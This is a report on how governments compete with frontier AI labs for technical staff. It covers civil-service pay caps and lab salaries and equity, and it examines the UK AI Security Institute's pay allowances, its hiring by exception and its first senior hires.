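# How governments compete with frontier AI labs for technical staff

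## How governments hire and pay, and what frontier labs offer

Governments that want to test, regulate or use advanced AI need staff who understand how companies build it. Most people with that knowledge work or could work for frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Since 2023, several governments have set up technical units that recruit from the same small pool. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute, the United States has a testing centre inside its Commerce Department, and the European Union has an AI Office that enforces its AI law.

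These units belong to civil services whose rules on pay and hiring long predate the technology. Private companies face few such limits. In 2026, the leading labs advertise salaries of about 1.3 to 4.3 times the ordinary US federal maximum, excluding shares.

### Pay scales and pay caps

A pay scale is a fixed table that sets a public employee's salary by grade. A manager describes the duties of a post, and a personnel specialist matches them to a grade. The salary depends very little on what a rival employer would pay the same person. Pay scales are meant to keep pay fair (equal pay for equal duties), stop officials from rewarding their friends, and let a finance ministry predict the wage bill. Many systems also have a pay cap, a legal limit on salary that applies to every job.

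Most white-collar US federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-GS* lists salaries from $22,584 at the bottom to $164,301 at the top. The highest grade, GS-15, starts at $126,384 and each step adds $4,213. An employee normally needs 18 years to climb from the first step to the tenth. Staff in expensive cities also get a percentage supplement, which is 46.34% in the San Francisco area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, according to FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF*.

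General Schedule pay, including the local supplement, is capped at level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate table for senior political appointees. That level is $197,200 (Federal Register, 2026). The cap affects the top grade even in Dallas, where the last three steps of grade 15 all pay $197,200 in NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for staff there. In San Francisco, applying the local supplement to the base table takes GS-15 past the cap at step 3, so eight of the ten steps pay the same. The top two steps of GS-14 also reach the cap, so an engineer at the top of GS-14 in San Francisco could be promoted to GS-15 without a raise.

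Agencies can go somewhat higher. Senior-level and scientific posts have their own range, $151,661 to $228,000 according to the Federal Register. Agencies can also pay bonuses. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, puts the usual limit on staff bonuses at 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. A further ceiling limited salary and bonuses together to $250,600 in 2025. OPM can lift a few posts above that through "critical position pay".

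The yearly pay rise is a political decision. OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* records that the president used his legal power to replace the statutory plan with his own, which raised the whole pay schedule by 1% and kept local supplements at their 2025 percentages.

The Treasury has ultimate responsibility for civil-service pay in Britain but delegates the detail, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service pay*. Under the *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026), each department sets its own pay below the senior civil service, within central controls. The relevant grades for technical staff are, in ascending order, senior executive officer, Grade 7 and Grade 6, which is just below the senior civil service. In April 2026 the UK institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed Grade 7 at £54,415 to £64,995 and Grade 6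 at £67,250 to £79,440. Its Grade 7 range was the same in London as in Northern Ireland. The best official figure for senior executive officers is in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics data browser*, which gives a median salary of £45,800 for those who left the civil service in 2025.

British pay ranges lack the automatic steps of the American table. Departments may make average awards of up to 3.5% in 2026–27, according to *Pay progression for Senior Civil Servants is welcome*, a statement from the FDA, the union for senior officials, but only the senior civil service has gained a system for moving up through the range. So a Grade 7 who starts near £54,415 has no set route to £64,995. Even pay at the top of the structure looks modest beside a lab's. DSIT offered up to £174,000 for a director general for AI and emerging technology, according to Dunton (2026), *DSIT offers £174k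 for AI and emerging tech DG*.

The European Union uses a similar pay table. Permanent administrators hold grades from AD 5, the usual entry point for graduates, to AD 16, with steps inside each grade. Contract agents, who work on fixed terms and fill many technical posts, are paid on a separate, lower scale.

Managers who cannot raise pay within a grade tend to put staff in a higher grade instead. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, cites Jack Worlidge of the Institute for Government, who attributes much of the growth in Britain's upper-middle ranks to early promotion and to jobs advertised at higher grades, both responses to inflation eroding pay. Grades 6 and 7 grew from 9.7% of the civil service in 2016 to 16.7% in 2026. Using higher grades this way makes the pay scale more flexible than it looks, but a person's grade is no longer a reliable guide to the work they do.

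### What the labs advertise

US labs publish salary ranges in their job adverts, so salaries are easy to compare. OpenAI's advert for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* lists $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity (shares or rights to shares in the company). The work includes measuring whether AI agents behave safely, so it overlaps heavily with what a government testing unit does. Another OpenAI safety post, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, offers $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity.

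Anthropic's pay ranges are similar. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) lists $350,000 to $500,000. Its *Applied AI, Research Engineer* (2026), a job helping customers adopt the company's models, lists $300,000 to $400,000. The widest range is $350,000 to $850,000, in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations* (2026). Most of these ranges start well above the most a federal employee can earn with every bonus included.

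Salary is the smaller part of the package. Job adverts rarely state the value of the equity, but Anthropic had to disclose company-wide costs as it prepared to sell shares to the public in late 2026. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month. That is nearly $1.3 million a year each. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news item relaying Business Insider, reports that $1.1 billion of the total was stock. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the headcount at roughly 5,300 at the end of September, so the stock comes to about $830,000 per employee per year.

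That average is an accounting cost that covers everyone from recruiters to chief scientists, and it doesn't show what a new hire receives. Until the offering, employees also could not simply sell their shares on an exchange. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no public market had existed for the shares and estimates a price of $70 to $78 each. A sensible candidate would have discounted their paper value, though even a heavy discount would have left a large sum.

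### From job description to first day

Suppose a government unit wants an engineer to test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks. The manager first needs money for the post and permission to fill it. Then someone writes the job description and a personnel office assigns a grade. This can take weeks before any candidate hears of the job, because standard descriptions for IT staff fit such work badly. For this reason, some participants at a 2024 roundtable on AI hiring in the US government wanted agencies to agree on common definitions of AI roles, according to *Government as an Employer of AI Talent* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025).

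The unit then advertises the job. By default, the British civil service hires through fair and open competition, which means advertising each job and filling it on merit through a set process. The US competitive service works on the same principle and formally rates and ranks applicants. The advert has to stay open for a set period, after which reviewers score each application against published criteria. Reviewers who are personnel generalists may struggle to tell a strong machine-learning engineer from someone who has copied the right words into a CV. A panel then interviews the shortlist, which can take a fortnight to schedule because the three panel members have other jobs.

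The successful candidate gets a conditional offer, with little room to negotiate. Investigators then check identity, criminal record and, for sensitive work, finances and foreign contacts. This usually takes longer for candidates who have lived in several countries. Most US civil-service posts are open only to citizens, whereas Anthropic tells applicants that it sponsors visas and retains an immigration lawyer. US ethics rules also bar federal employees from working on official matters that would affect their own financial interests, so an engineer who holds lab stock may have to sell it or stay away from the models that the unit wants tested. The candidate can resign from their current job only after all this, and must then serve out any notice before starting.

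An executive order of January 2025 set a goal of hiring federal employees in under 80 days on average. A lab doesn't have to advertise jobs, score applicants or wait, and can make an offer once its interviewers agree.

The evidence conflicts on how much slow hiring matters compared with pay. When one participant at the 2024 roundtable argued that plenty of technologists wanted to work for government but were driven away by slow hiring, others quickly agreed, and Hague and colleagues report that many thought this was the crucial problem. The America First Policy Institute takes nearly the opposite view. OPM has already given agencies direct-hire authority for AI posts until 2028, which lets them skip most of the rating and ranking of candidates, and the think tank still finds that attracting suitable candidates is harder than selecting them.

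Neither source has data on applicants who withdrew. The roundtable was invitation-only and anonymous, and its participants counted programme managers and policy analysts as AI talent, while the think tank was writing about top researchers. Both could easily be right. Speed probably matters most to a capable engineer whose alternative is an ordinary technology job, and pay to someone with an offer from a frontier lab. Direct-hire authority also does not change the grading of the post, the vetting or the pay cap, so even a direct hire may take months.

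### Rules that slow the work itself

The two employers also differ in how easily staff can get the tools and computing power they need. A lab researcher who needs a new software tool or a thousand more processors asks a colleague who controls the budget, while a government researcher may have to go through procurement, the formal process by which public bodies buy things. A brief from the America First Policy Institute gives the example of the Pentagon, which must label each expense as research, procurement or maintenance. Modern software is all three at once, and the mismatch routinely delays purchases for months or stops them altogether. The same brief reports a shortage of secure computers for running AI on classified material, which are basic equipment for model testers.

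Publication rules can also make government jobs less attractive to researchers, who build their reputations on published work. Public bodies commonly review what their staff want to publish, to protect secrets and to avoid announcing policy by accident, and a long review makes it harder for government scientists to build a reputation. Labs can offer the chance to publish, and one of the OpenAI adverts above lists externally publishable research among the duties, though labs also hold back a good deal of their work.

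Career progression is also a problem, because in most civil services the way to a higher grade is to manage more people, and the best engineer on a team may not want to. The US senior-level and scientific posts are a narrow exception. Agencies sometimes hire technical recruits at GS-13 to GS-15 to narrow the pay gap, but some participants at the roundtable warned that these recruits can stall early in their careers because they start near the top of the pay scale. Some also described specialists who arrived to build advanced tools and ended up doing general IT work. It is hard to know from one afternoon's discussion how common that is, but it would undo government's main advantage, interesting work that nobody else can do.

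### The candidate's choice as a formula

All of this can go into a simple inequality. A candidate accepts the government job if

G + M + L + C ≥ S + dE

Here G is the government's yearly pay, and M, L and C are the yearly money values the candidate places on the mission, what they expect to learn, and later career gains. In the lab's offer, S is the salary, E is the paper value of a year's equity, and d is the fraction of that paper value, from 0 to 1, that the candidate expects to realize.

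The bottom of the salary range for Anthropic's alignment science post is $350,000, which is $152,800 more than the General Schedule cap of $197,200, excluding equity. To choose government, a recruit at the cap would have to value its mission, learning and career benefits together at at least that much a year. Some people would plausibly accept a gap that large for a year or two. A recruit at the first step of GS-13 in San Francisco, earning about $133,000, would face a gap of about $217,000.

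Now add equity, using the company-wide average of $830,000 as a rough stand-in for E.

| Share of paper equity the candidate counts (d) | Lab pay per year | What M + L + C must reach | As a multiple of the $197,200 salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $350,000 | $152,800 | 0.8 |
| 10% | $433,000 | $235,800 | 1.2 |
| 50% | $765,000 | $567,800 | 2.9 |
| All | $1,180,000 | $982,800 | 5.0 |

A new hire on the lowest advertised salary probably gets less stock than the average, so the last row overstates the pay gap for that person. A government could still hope to close the gap in salary alone with a good supplement and an attractive mission. But once a candidate counts even half of the average equity, no supplement that a finance ministry is likely to approve comes near closing the gap, and the outcome depends almost entirely on M, L and C.

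C differs from the other terms because its gains come after the job ends. Suppose two years in government would raise someone's later pay by $50,000 a year for five years. That is $250,000, or $125,000 for each year served, which covers most of the gap in the first row. If the person stayed ten years, the same gain would come to only $25,000 for each year served. This is one reason governments find it easier to bring in technical people for short periods than to keep them.

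M is the hardest to estimate because labs have missions too. The OpenAI team behind the agent-safety advert describes its purpose as reducing "severe unintended outcomes" from AI agents, and a researcher who cares about safety may believe that the work does more good inside the company. M should therefore reflect how much more the candidate values the government's mission than the lab's, and for some candidates it will be negative. Money isn't always decisive for lab researchers either. Kabir mentions one who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year.

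A government can try to change each term in the formula. The UK institute has raised G with a technical allowance on top of base salary, and field experiments have tried to measure how applicants weigh M against pay. The formula assumes that both offers arrive together. If the lab's offer comes in March and the government's in July, many candidates will never compare the two.

### Why the rules exist

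Government hiring and pay rules were introduced to curb favouritism, which is a reason not to simply scrap the pay tables and pay market rates. Before the rules, politicians in Britain and the United States gave public jobs to relatives and supporters. The Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 urged Britain to recruit by open examination, and the US Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883, after a disappointed office-seeker murdered President Garfield. Even the America First Policy Institute, which wants to loosen the hiring rules, accepts that their original aim was to combat favouritism.

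That danger remains, and it could easily arise in AI testing. If an official could choose a testing unit's staff without competition and pay them any sum, a lab with friends in government would have a strong incentive to suggest names. Rules on shareholdings matter too, even if they look petty to an engineer who must give up stock, because the public could hardly trust a safety test by someone whose savings rose when the model passed. Vetting is also important because testers may handle unreleased models and classified information about weapons.

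Fixed pay also has a practical defence. If a department pays one engineer four times as much as a colleague, the colleague will ask why, and so will the economists, doctors and lawyers in public service who could also earn more outside government. An exception for fifty people can therefore lead fifty thousand others to ask for higher pay.

Critics answer that the rules no longer provide much of this protection. Grade inflation has weakened the link between duties and pay, and a scoring system that generalists apply to specialist CVs may select for skill at filling in forms. The America First Policy Institute adds that strong protections against dismissal make managers reluctant to hire. These criticisms have merit, and most concern how agencies carry out the rules. An agency could have working engineers judge the applications, start vetting earlier, or publish the reasons for each high salary,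 and still fill the job by open competition. Pay is harder to fix, because better procedures cannot raise a salary from $197,200 to $350,000. A government that wants frontier researchers on anything close to market terms has to make open exceptions to its pay scale and defend them to the staff who remain on it.

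## UK AI Security Institute: pay supplements and faster hiring

The British government has openly made exceptions of this kind for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The institute pays technical staff up to £145,000 a year, about 1.8 times the top of DSIT's Grade 6 range, without changing the civil-service pay scale. It also hires many of them without fair and open competition.

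The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the prime minister launched in June 2023, and took its present form at the Bletchley Park summit that November. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until 2026, when the government divided that department's work among three others, according to DSIT's official page. The institute's page on the government's website now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office.

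### The technical allowance

The institute pays technical staff a base salary on the civil-service scale plus a technical allowance, which raises the total to a figure the institute sets according to role and experience. The two are paid together. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute calls the split "civil service terminology" and tells candidates they can spend the allowance as they like.

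Technical jobs have five levels, numbered 3 to 7. The figures below come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert for researchers to attack the safeguards of AI models and find weaknesses. Applications closed on 30 September 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
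| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base salary for Level 5 falls within DSIT's range for Grade 7, and the base salary for Levels 6 and 7 falls within its range for Grade 6. On paper, a Level 7 researcher is therefore an ordinary Grade 6 official with a large supplement. This is easier to defend than a new £145,000 grade, which every other Grade 6 official in the department could ask to join. The institute also keeps these jobs outside the civil service's existing pay framework for digital and data specialists, saying they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

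Splitting pay into a base salary and an allowance reduces staff pensions, because the employer contributes 28.97% of the base and nothing on the allowance. In 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* advert listed a Level 7 base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The pension contribution on that base was about £19,900, compared with about £42,000 if the whole £145,000 had been pensionable. By September 2026 the base had risen to £74,605 and the contribution to about £21,600, still some £20,000 below the £42,000 figure. The civil-service scheme pays a retirement income that depends on pensionable salary, so a low base means a smaller pension later. This matters more to people considering a whole career in government than to those who plan to stay two years.

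Total pay has not changed since 2025, though base salaries have. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, provides an intermediate data point.

| | 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 base | £42,495 | £44,195 | £47,355 |
| Level 4 allowance | £42,505–£52,505 | £40,805–£50,805 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| Level 4 total | £85,000–£95,000 | £85,000–£95,000 | £85,000–£95,000 |
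| Level 7 base | £68,770 | £71,525 | £74,605 |
| Level 7 allowance | £76,230 | £73,475 | £70,395 |
| Level 7 total | £145,000 | £145,000 | £145,000 |

At Level 4 the base rose by £4,860, or 11%, and the allowance fell by the same amount. A new recruit in September 2026 therefore got the same cash pay as one in 2025, but about £1,400 more in pension contributions. The totals seem to be fixed ceilings, so inflation lowers their real value each year. If the institute keeps them fixed, ordinary rises in base pay will gradually replace the allowance.

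The institute may also have less room to negotiate pay than it once had. Before it changed its name in February 2025, it advertised for a safeguard analysis lead on a base salary of £54,710 plus an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, according to the technology news site The Stack. Pay for that one job could vary by £30,000, while each of today's levels spans £10,000 at most.

Few recruits are likely to start on £145,000. The June 2026 advert, for research on whether testers can still trust their measurements of AI models, asked for hands-on research experience with large language models and a record of good work. The AI Security Institute expected to hire at Level 4, or perhaps Level 5 for an exceptional candidate, so most recruits would start on £85,000 to £95,000. A 2025 advert, the AI Safety Institute's *Research Director*, put senior technical pay at £105,000 to £145,000 in general but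 offered to consider going above £145,000 for that post.

### Hiring by exception

Higher pay would have helped less if candidates still had to wait months for an offer. The people the institute wanted were used to going from application to onboarding in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024, the institute took this problem to the Commission, the independent regulator of civil-service hiring.

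Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from fair and open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* page sets out ten categories, including secondments, former civil servants and highly specialist skills. The institute's published cases all fall under Exception 1, temporary appointments.

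Departments can make most temporary appointments of up to two years on their own authority. They need the Commission's approval in advance when the salary reaches the minimum for pay band 2 of the senior civil service, whatever the person's grade. Directors are normally in that band, and the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert of June 2026 offers a salary from £100,000. The allowance alone therefore probably takes an engineer at Level 5 or above over the threshold. Without a special arrangement, the institute would have had to seek the Commission's approval for each of these engineers separately.

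DSIT began by making a business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent government goal, and that the jobs needed specialised AI skills the department could not find elsewhere in government.

The Commission then piloted class approvals, which give a department permission for a set number of appointments of one type before it has identified the people. (A bulk approval also covers several appointments, but the department has to name everyone first.) The pilot started with a small number of posts. Its conditions covered the type of role and how the institute chose people, and required both technical and behavioural interviews.

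Those interviews make up most of the selection process. The AI Security Institute lists six possible stages for its red-team researchers: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. Candidates talk to people from the team they would join, which should help where HR generalists have been scoring specialist CVs. They can apply through Greenhouse, a commercial recruitment site, but the institute's *Privacy policy* says every successful applicant still receives the formal offer through the civil service's jobs website.

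After each appointment, the department reports the details to the Civil Service Commission, which checks that the institute has kept to the conditions. As the institute's processes and reporting improved, the Commission allowed it more exceptions. The Commission has since extended the method to other organisations, and issued ten class approvals across government in 2024–25, according to its annual report. One let the Ministry of Defence bring in Australian staff for the AUKUS submarine programme.

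Finally, twice a year the Commission publishes the names of people whom departments have appointed this way at or above the pay-band-2 threshold. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) covers April to September 2025 and lists 33 people. Fifteen were appointed by the institute, all on temporary 24-month appointments, to jobs ranging from head of alignment and chief information security officer to software engineer. The other eighteen are secondees, on loan from an outside employer, so the institute was the only body on the list that used the method to hire its own staff. The institute made at least fifteen hires by exception in those months, but the total may be higher because the list omits lower-paid staff and names that the Commission withheld for confidentiality. The list also doesn't include salaries.

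It is hard to tell how much time this saves. The Commission's account gives no figure for the institute's own hiring, and quotes Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, saying only that the process let the institute compete successfully. The Commission and Leung both had an interest in presenting the pilot as a success. A week seems very unlikely for a process with up to six stages followed by background checks, and would be quick even for a company, since most people have to serve notice. The class approval does clearly remove the wait for permission in each case.

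The institute still advertises many jobs publicly and tests applicants, so an exception doesn't mean that a manager can simply pick a friend. Its 2025 software engineer advert included the standard line about fair and open competition. The technical adverts of June and September 2026 omit that line, which suggests that the institute now treats exceptions as the usual route for technical staff, although a new template could also explain the omission.

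### Nationality and vetting

The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, a large advantage over most US agencies. Its director and non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil-service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

Vetting limits some of the AI Security Institute's freedom in hiring. Every recruit needs a criminal-record check and basic personnel clearance before starting. For the red-team posts, the institute also strongly prefers people who can pass a counter-terrorist check. It tells candidates that this check, like the higher Security Clearance, usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the level for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten or more.

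The institute could sponsor a visa for a researcher in San Francisco but be unable to put them on some of its work because of vetting requirements. A 2025 advert, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, required Security Clearance from the start and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting. The institute states the requirement in each advert, and some roles need only basic vetting. But the jobs closest to intelligence and national security draw on a much smaller pool of candidates than the nationality rule alone would allow.

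### Funding and staff

In 2023 DSIT had 14 AI researchers, all in the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the department's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, it told applicants for the director's job. That is fast growth for a government unit, and much of it came before the Commission extended class approvals beyond a pilot. Recruitment may have slowed since. In October 2026 the institute's vacancy page had eight entries, four of which were invitations to express interest rather than specific posts.

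The institute received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, the government's multi-year budget settlement, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not state the period the money covers.

These sums are large compared with the institute's wage bill. If it had 100 technical staff and paid each of them £145,000, it would spend £14.5 million a year on their salaries, before pensions and payroll taxes. The original £240 million over three years is £80 million a year. A £50,000 raise for each of the 100 would add £5 million a year. The institute has other expenses, including computing and research grants (its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to outside teams), but it could probably afford to pay its researchers more.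 The obstacle is more likely to be how their pay would compare with that of other civil servants.

### Senior pay and retention

The institute does not regard its pay problem as solved. In 2026 it advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* to work full time on pay and retention, alongside a separate project lead for pay. The duties include the technical allowance, individual senior pay cases, "non-standard reward approaches" and collecting market data. The institute described these matters as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer, and listed "improved clarity and momentum on senior pay and technical allowance issues" as a measure of success.

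The institute's director can earn less than some of its researchers. The June 2026 advert offered £100,000 to £162,500 to run the institute jointly with its chief research officer. At the bottom of that range, the director would earn £5,000 less than the lowest-paid Level 5 researcher. The director also gets pension contributions on the full salary, worth £28,970 a year at the minimum, but a Level 7 researcher still receives nearly £38,000 more when these are included. Higher up the range, the director would earn more than these researchers. The institute could pay senior managers more, but they belong to the senior civil service, whose pay attracts attention across government.

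Turnover is harder to measure because the Commission's lists of people hired by exception don't record departures, and the adverts don't give resignation rates. The emphasis on retention in the pay lead's job suggests that the institute has lost people it wanted to keep, or expects to. The first real evidence may come in 2027, when the 24-month appointments from April 2025 end. The institute will need the Commission's approval to keep those people on similar terms, and the Commission publishes the high-paid exceptions it approves.

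### Weak points of the arrangement

Unequal pay is the most visible drawback of the supplements. The pay and reward lead, a senior executive officer who would help design the allowance, would earn £44,620. In June 2026 a Level 4 researcher had a base salary of £44,195 and an allowance of at least £40,805, which together come to nearly twice as much. No staff survey shows whether this causes resentment, and many people accept that an engineer with an offer from Anthropic costs more. But ordinary civil servants can leave too, and the institute depends on them to brief ministers, buy computers and get researchers through vetting.

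The allowance also gives managers a reason to call a job technical. The Commission's 2025 list includes a technical engagement lead and a technical programme manager as well as research engineers. The first two posts may well need deep knowledge of AI, but as more jobs qualify, it becomes harder to explain to an official whose job narrowly misses out why it does not.

Dependence on exceptions could be the more serious problem, because the case for them weakens with time. Half of DSIT's argument was that it had to set up a team quickly, and the institute is now three years old. After a 2024 review, the Commission told departments to use temporary exceptions only while a full competition is impossible or impracticable, and to plan who will do the job afterwards. The institute could still argue that the skills remain scarce, but it would then be asking for a permanent exception, which Exception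 1 is not meant to provide.

The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, currently refuses few requests for exceptions. In 2024–25 it considered 461 requests of all kinds, turned down eight and approved another 32 only in part. It refused none of the 126 requests for new appointments at or above pay band 2. The Commission may be lenient, or departments may discuss cases with it beforehand and drop the weak ones. Requests for extensions at that level were slightly less successful, with two of 49 refused and six partially approved. A temporary recruit can also become permanent if the department uses a merit-based process that the Commission has approved. Recruits therefore have a good chance of staying, but the institute can promise candidates only two years.

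The arrangement is also exposed to politics. The 2024 review followed public interest in several appointments by exception that summer, and it found that departments had occasionally failed to justify an appointment fully. DSIT's *Response* to a request for its own numbers pointed out that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute. Exceptions are common enough to attract scrutiny. The Commission considered 442 in the first eleven months of 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025). A scandal over a political appointment elsewhere could easily lead to tighter rules for everyone, including engineers. The move to the Cabinet Office adds some uncertainty, since the Commission had agreed the exceptions with DSIT. The Commission's 2024–25 audit rated DSIT's recruitment "fair" and the Cabinet Office's "needs improvement",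 the lowest rating any department received.

At an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, a Level 7 researcher's £145,000, including the allowance, is about $196,000, almost exactly the US General Schedule cap. That is about $154,000 less than the $350,000 minimum for Anthropic's alignment science post. Without the allowance, the difference would be about $249,000, so the allowance closes a little under two-fifths of the salary gap. It does not compensate for the shares a lab may offer. A lab's London office may pay less than its American one, which would narrow the gap. But a recruit in the middle of Level 4, on £90,000, would be about $228,000 behind if the same lab job were open to them.

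The institute tries to make up for the remaining pay gap with the work itself. In its job adverts, it offers early access to unreleased models from several companies, ample computing power, direct contact with the prime minister's office and the chance to publish. A lab can easily match the computing power, but it is unlikely to offer its researchers access to a competitor's unreleased models.

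## UK AI Security Institute: the first senior hires and their influence

Labs show the institute unreleased models voluntarily, since no British law requires them to. One explanation is that a few respected scientists, hired early, drew other researchers to the institute, and that their combined skill persuaded the labs to grant access, which gave ministers information they could not get elsewhere. There is fairly good evidence that ministers gained something useful, much weaker evidence that well-known scientists attracted other staff, and mixed evidence that skill won the access.

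### An outside chair

The institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads.

That June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in more than 50 AI companies, to chair its new Frontier AI Taskforce. He took no salary. Two months earlier he had written a widely read Financial Times essay warning about a corporate race towards "God-like" AI. The taskforce started with £100 million, which Hogarth described as the largest investment any state had made in AI safety, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023).

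Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, whereas the head of such a small team would normally report to a minister through several layers of officials. This access probably helped with hiring as well as policy, since the case for hiring exceptions rested partly on urgency and the prime minister had announced the goal himself.

### The first researchers

The taskforce's first senior hires, in the summer of 2023, were Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, and David Krueger, an AI safety academic. Gal became a research director. In October the taskforce announced a second research director, Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for her work on the social effects of algorithms. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, had joined by the start of 2024.

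In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced two more research directors. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a proposed way to supervise AI systems more capable than people, in which two systems argue against each other and a human judges the result. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, joined to lead research on how AI affects society.

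The same report said that Krueger was returning to academic work and advocacy after six months, and that Chowdhury was giving up her post, partly to concentrate on other projects. Two of the first six prominent figures had therefore left within eight months of the taskforce's launch. Most of the others stayed much longer. In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute still listed Irving as chief scientist, Summerfield as a research director and Leung as chief technology officer, though Gal was no longer on its list of leaders.

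Hogarth measured progress by adding up his team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024, when the institute had 23 technical researchers, or about seven years each if the total covers only them. The total was a sensible measure when the aim was to convince labs that the government had serious people, but it is a poor measure of how good their work is. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, was 25 in 2026 and would have added almost nothing to the total.

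### Why Irving left a lab

*Why I joined AISI* explains Irving's move to the institute in April 2024, after about ten years in machine learning. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly relative to AI. Every existing method still had to pass conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could confidently rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. Irving expected good solutions to exist, given enough time, and thought governments could help provide that time by getting companies to coordinate. Market pressure kept pushing the labs towards speed, even though most people there meant well.

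He also thought he could achieve more in government because so few senior researchers worked there. He believed all safety work was short of staff, especially technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

Finally, Irving worried that safety work inside a lab could also speed up AI development by helping the company advance. He believed the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but he found the tradeoff uncomfortable to live with every day and called it a "personal relief" to do work he was confident was good overall.

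These reasons are more specific than a general wish to serve the public. A lab can offer safety research, often with more computing power, but it can't offer a role inside government or remove the worry that working there speeds up AI. That worry gives the institute an advantage only with people who have it. The scarcity argument also weakens with each senior recruit, and Irving himself says it would be bad if every technical safety researcher worked near policy.

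Irving's essay appeared on the institute's website and ends with an invitation to apply, so it is hardly neutral. It also doesn't discuss pay, and someone who has spent a decade at leading AI companies can probably accept a pay cut more easily than a recent graduate.

### A startup in the government

The institute describes itself as a "startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of a private company. Irving gives an example from when he was deciding whether to join. He asked what he would do there, since other people were already running the tests of dangerous capabilities. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. In an ordinary civil-service competition, the department would have fixed the job description first. He later spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular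 AI system is safe enough to use.

He also praises the mix of colleagues from machine learning, diplomacy, law and the civil service, who agree on the goals but argue about how to reach them.

Many employees gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join the institute, according to The Star, and some call their time there a government "tour of duty". The phrase fits the institute's two-year appointments and implies that people expect to leave. Davies, an American, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

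Accounts of how hard it is to recruit differ. Hogarth told TIME in 2023 that many formidable researchers were undeterred by lower salaries, because a community of them had "been waiting for an opportunity" to do public service. In 2026, The Star listed recruitment among the institute's challenges. Both accounts are plausible. If many willing researchers were waiting in 2023, the first round of hiring would have taken the keenest, and later rounds would have had to persuade people who were less sure. The labs' pay and share values also rose enormously in those three years. Neither account includes people who turned the institute down.

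### Whether well-known names brought in other staff

The best direct evidence that well-known hires attract others is an anecdote. When Hogarth and a ministerial adviser began hiring in July 2023, one potential recruit told them, "I don't know if you'll ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving." Hogarth repeated the remark when Irving joined, and urged researchers who would love to work with Irving, Summerfield, Leung and Gal to apply. He clearly believed that such hires would draw more applicants, and the remark shows that at least one candidate was thinking about who else would come.

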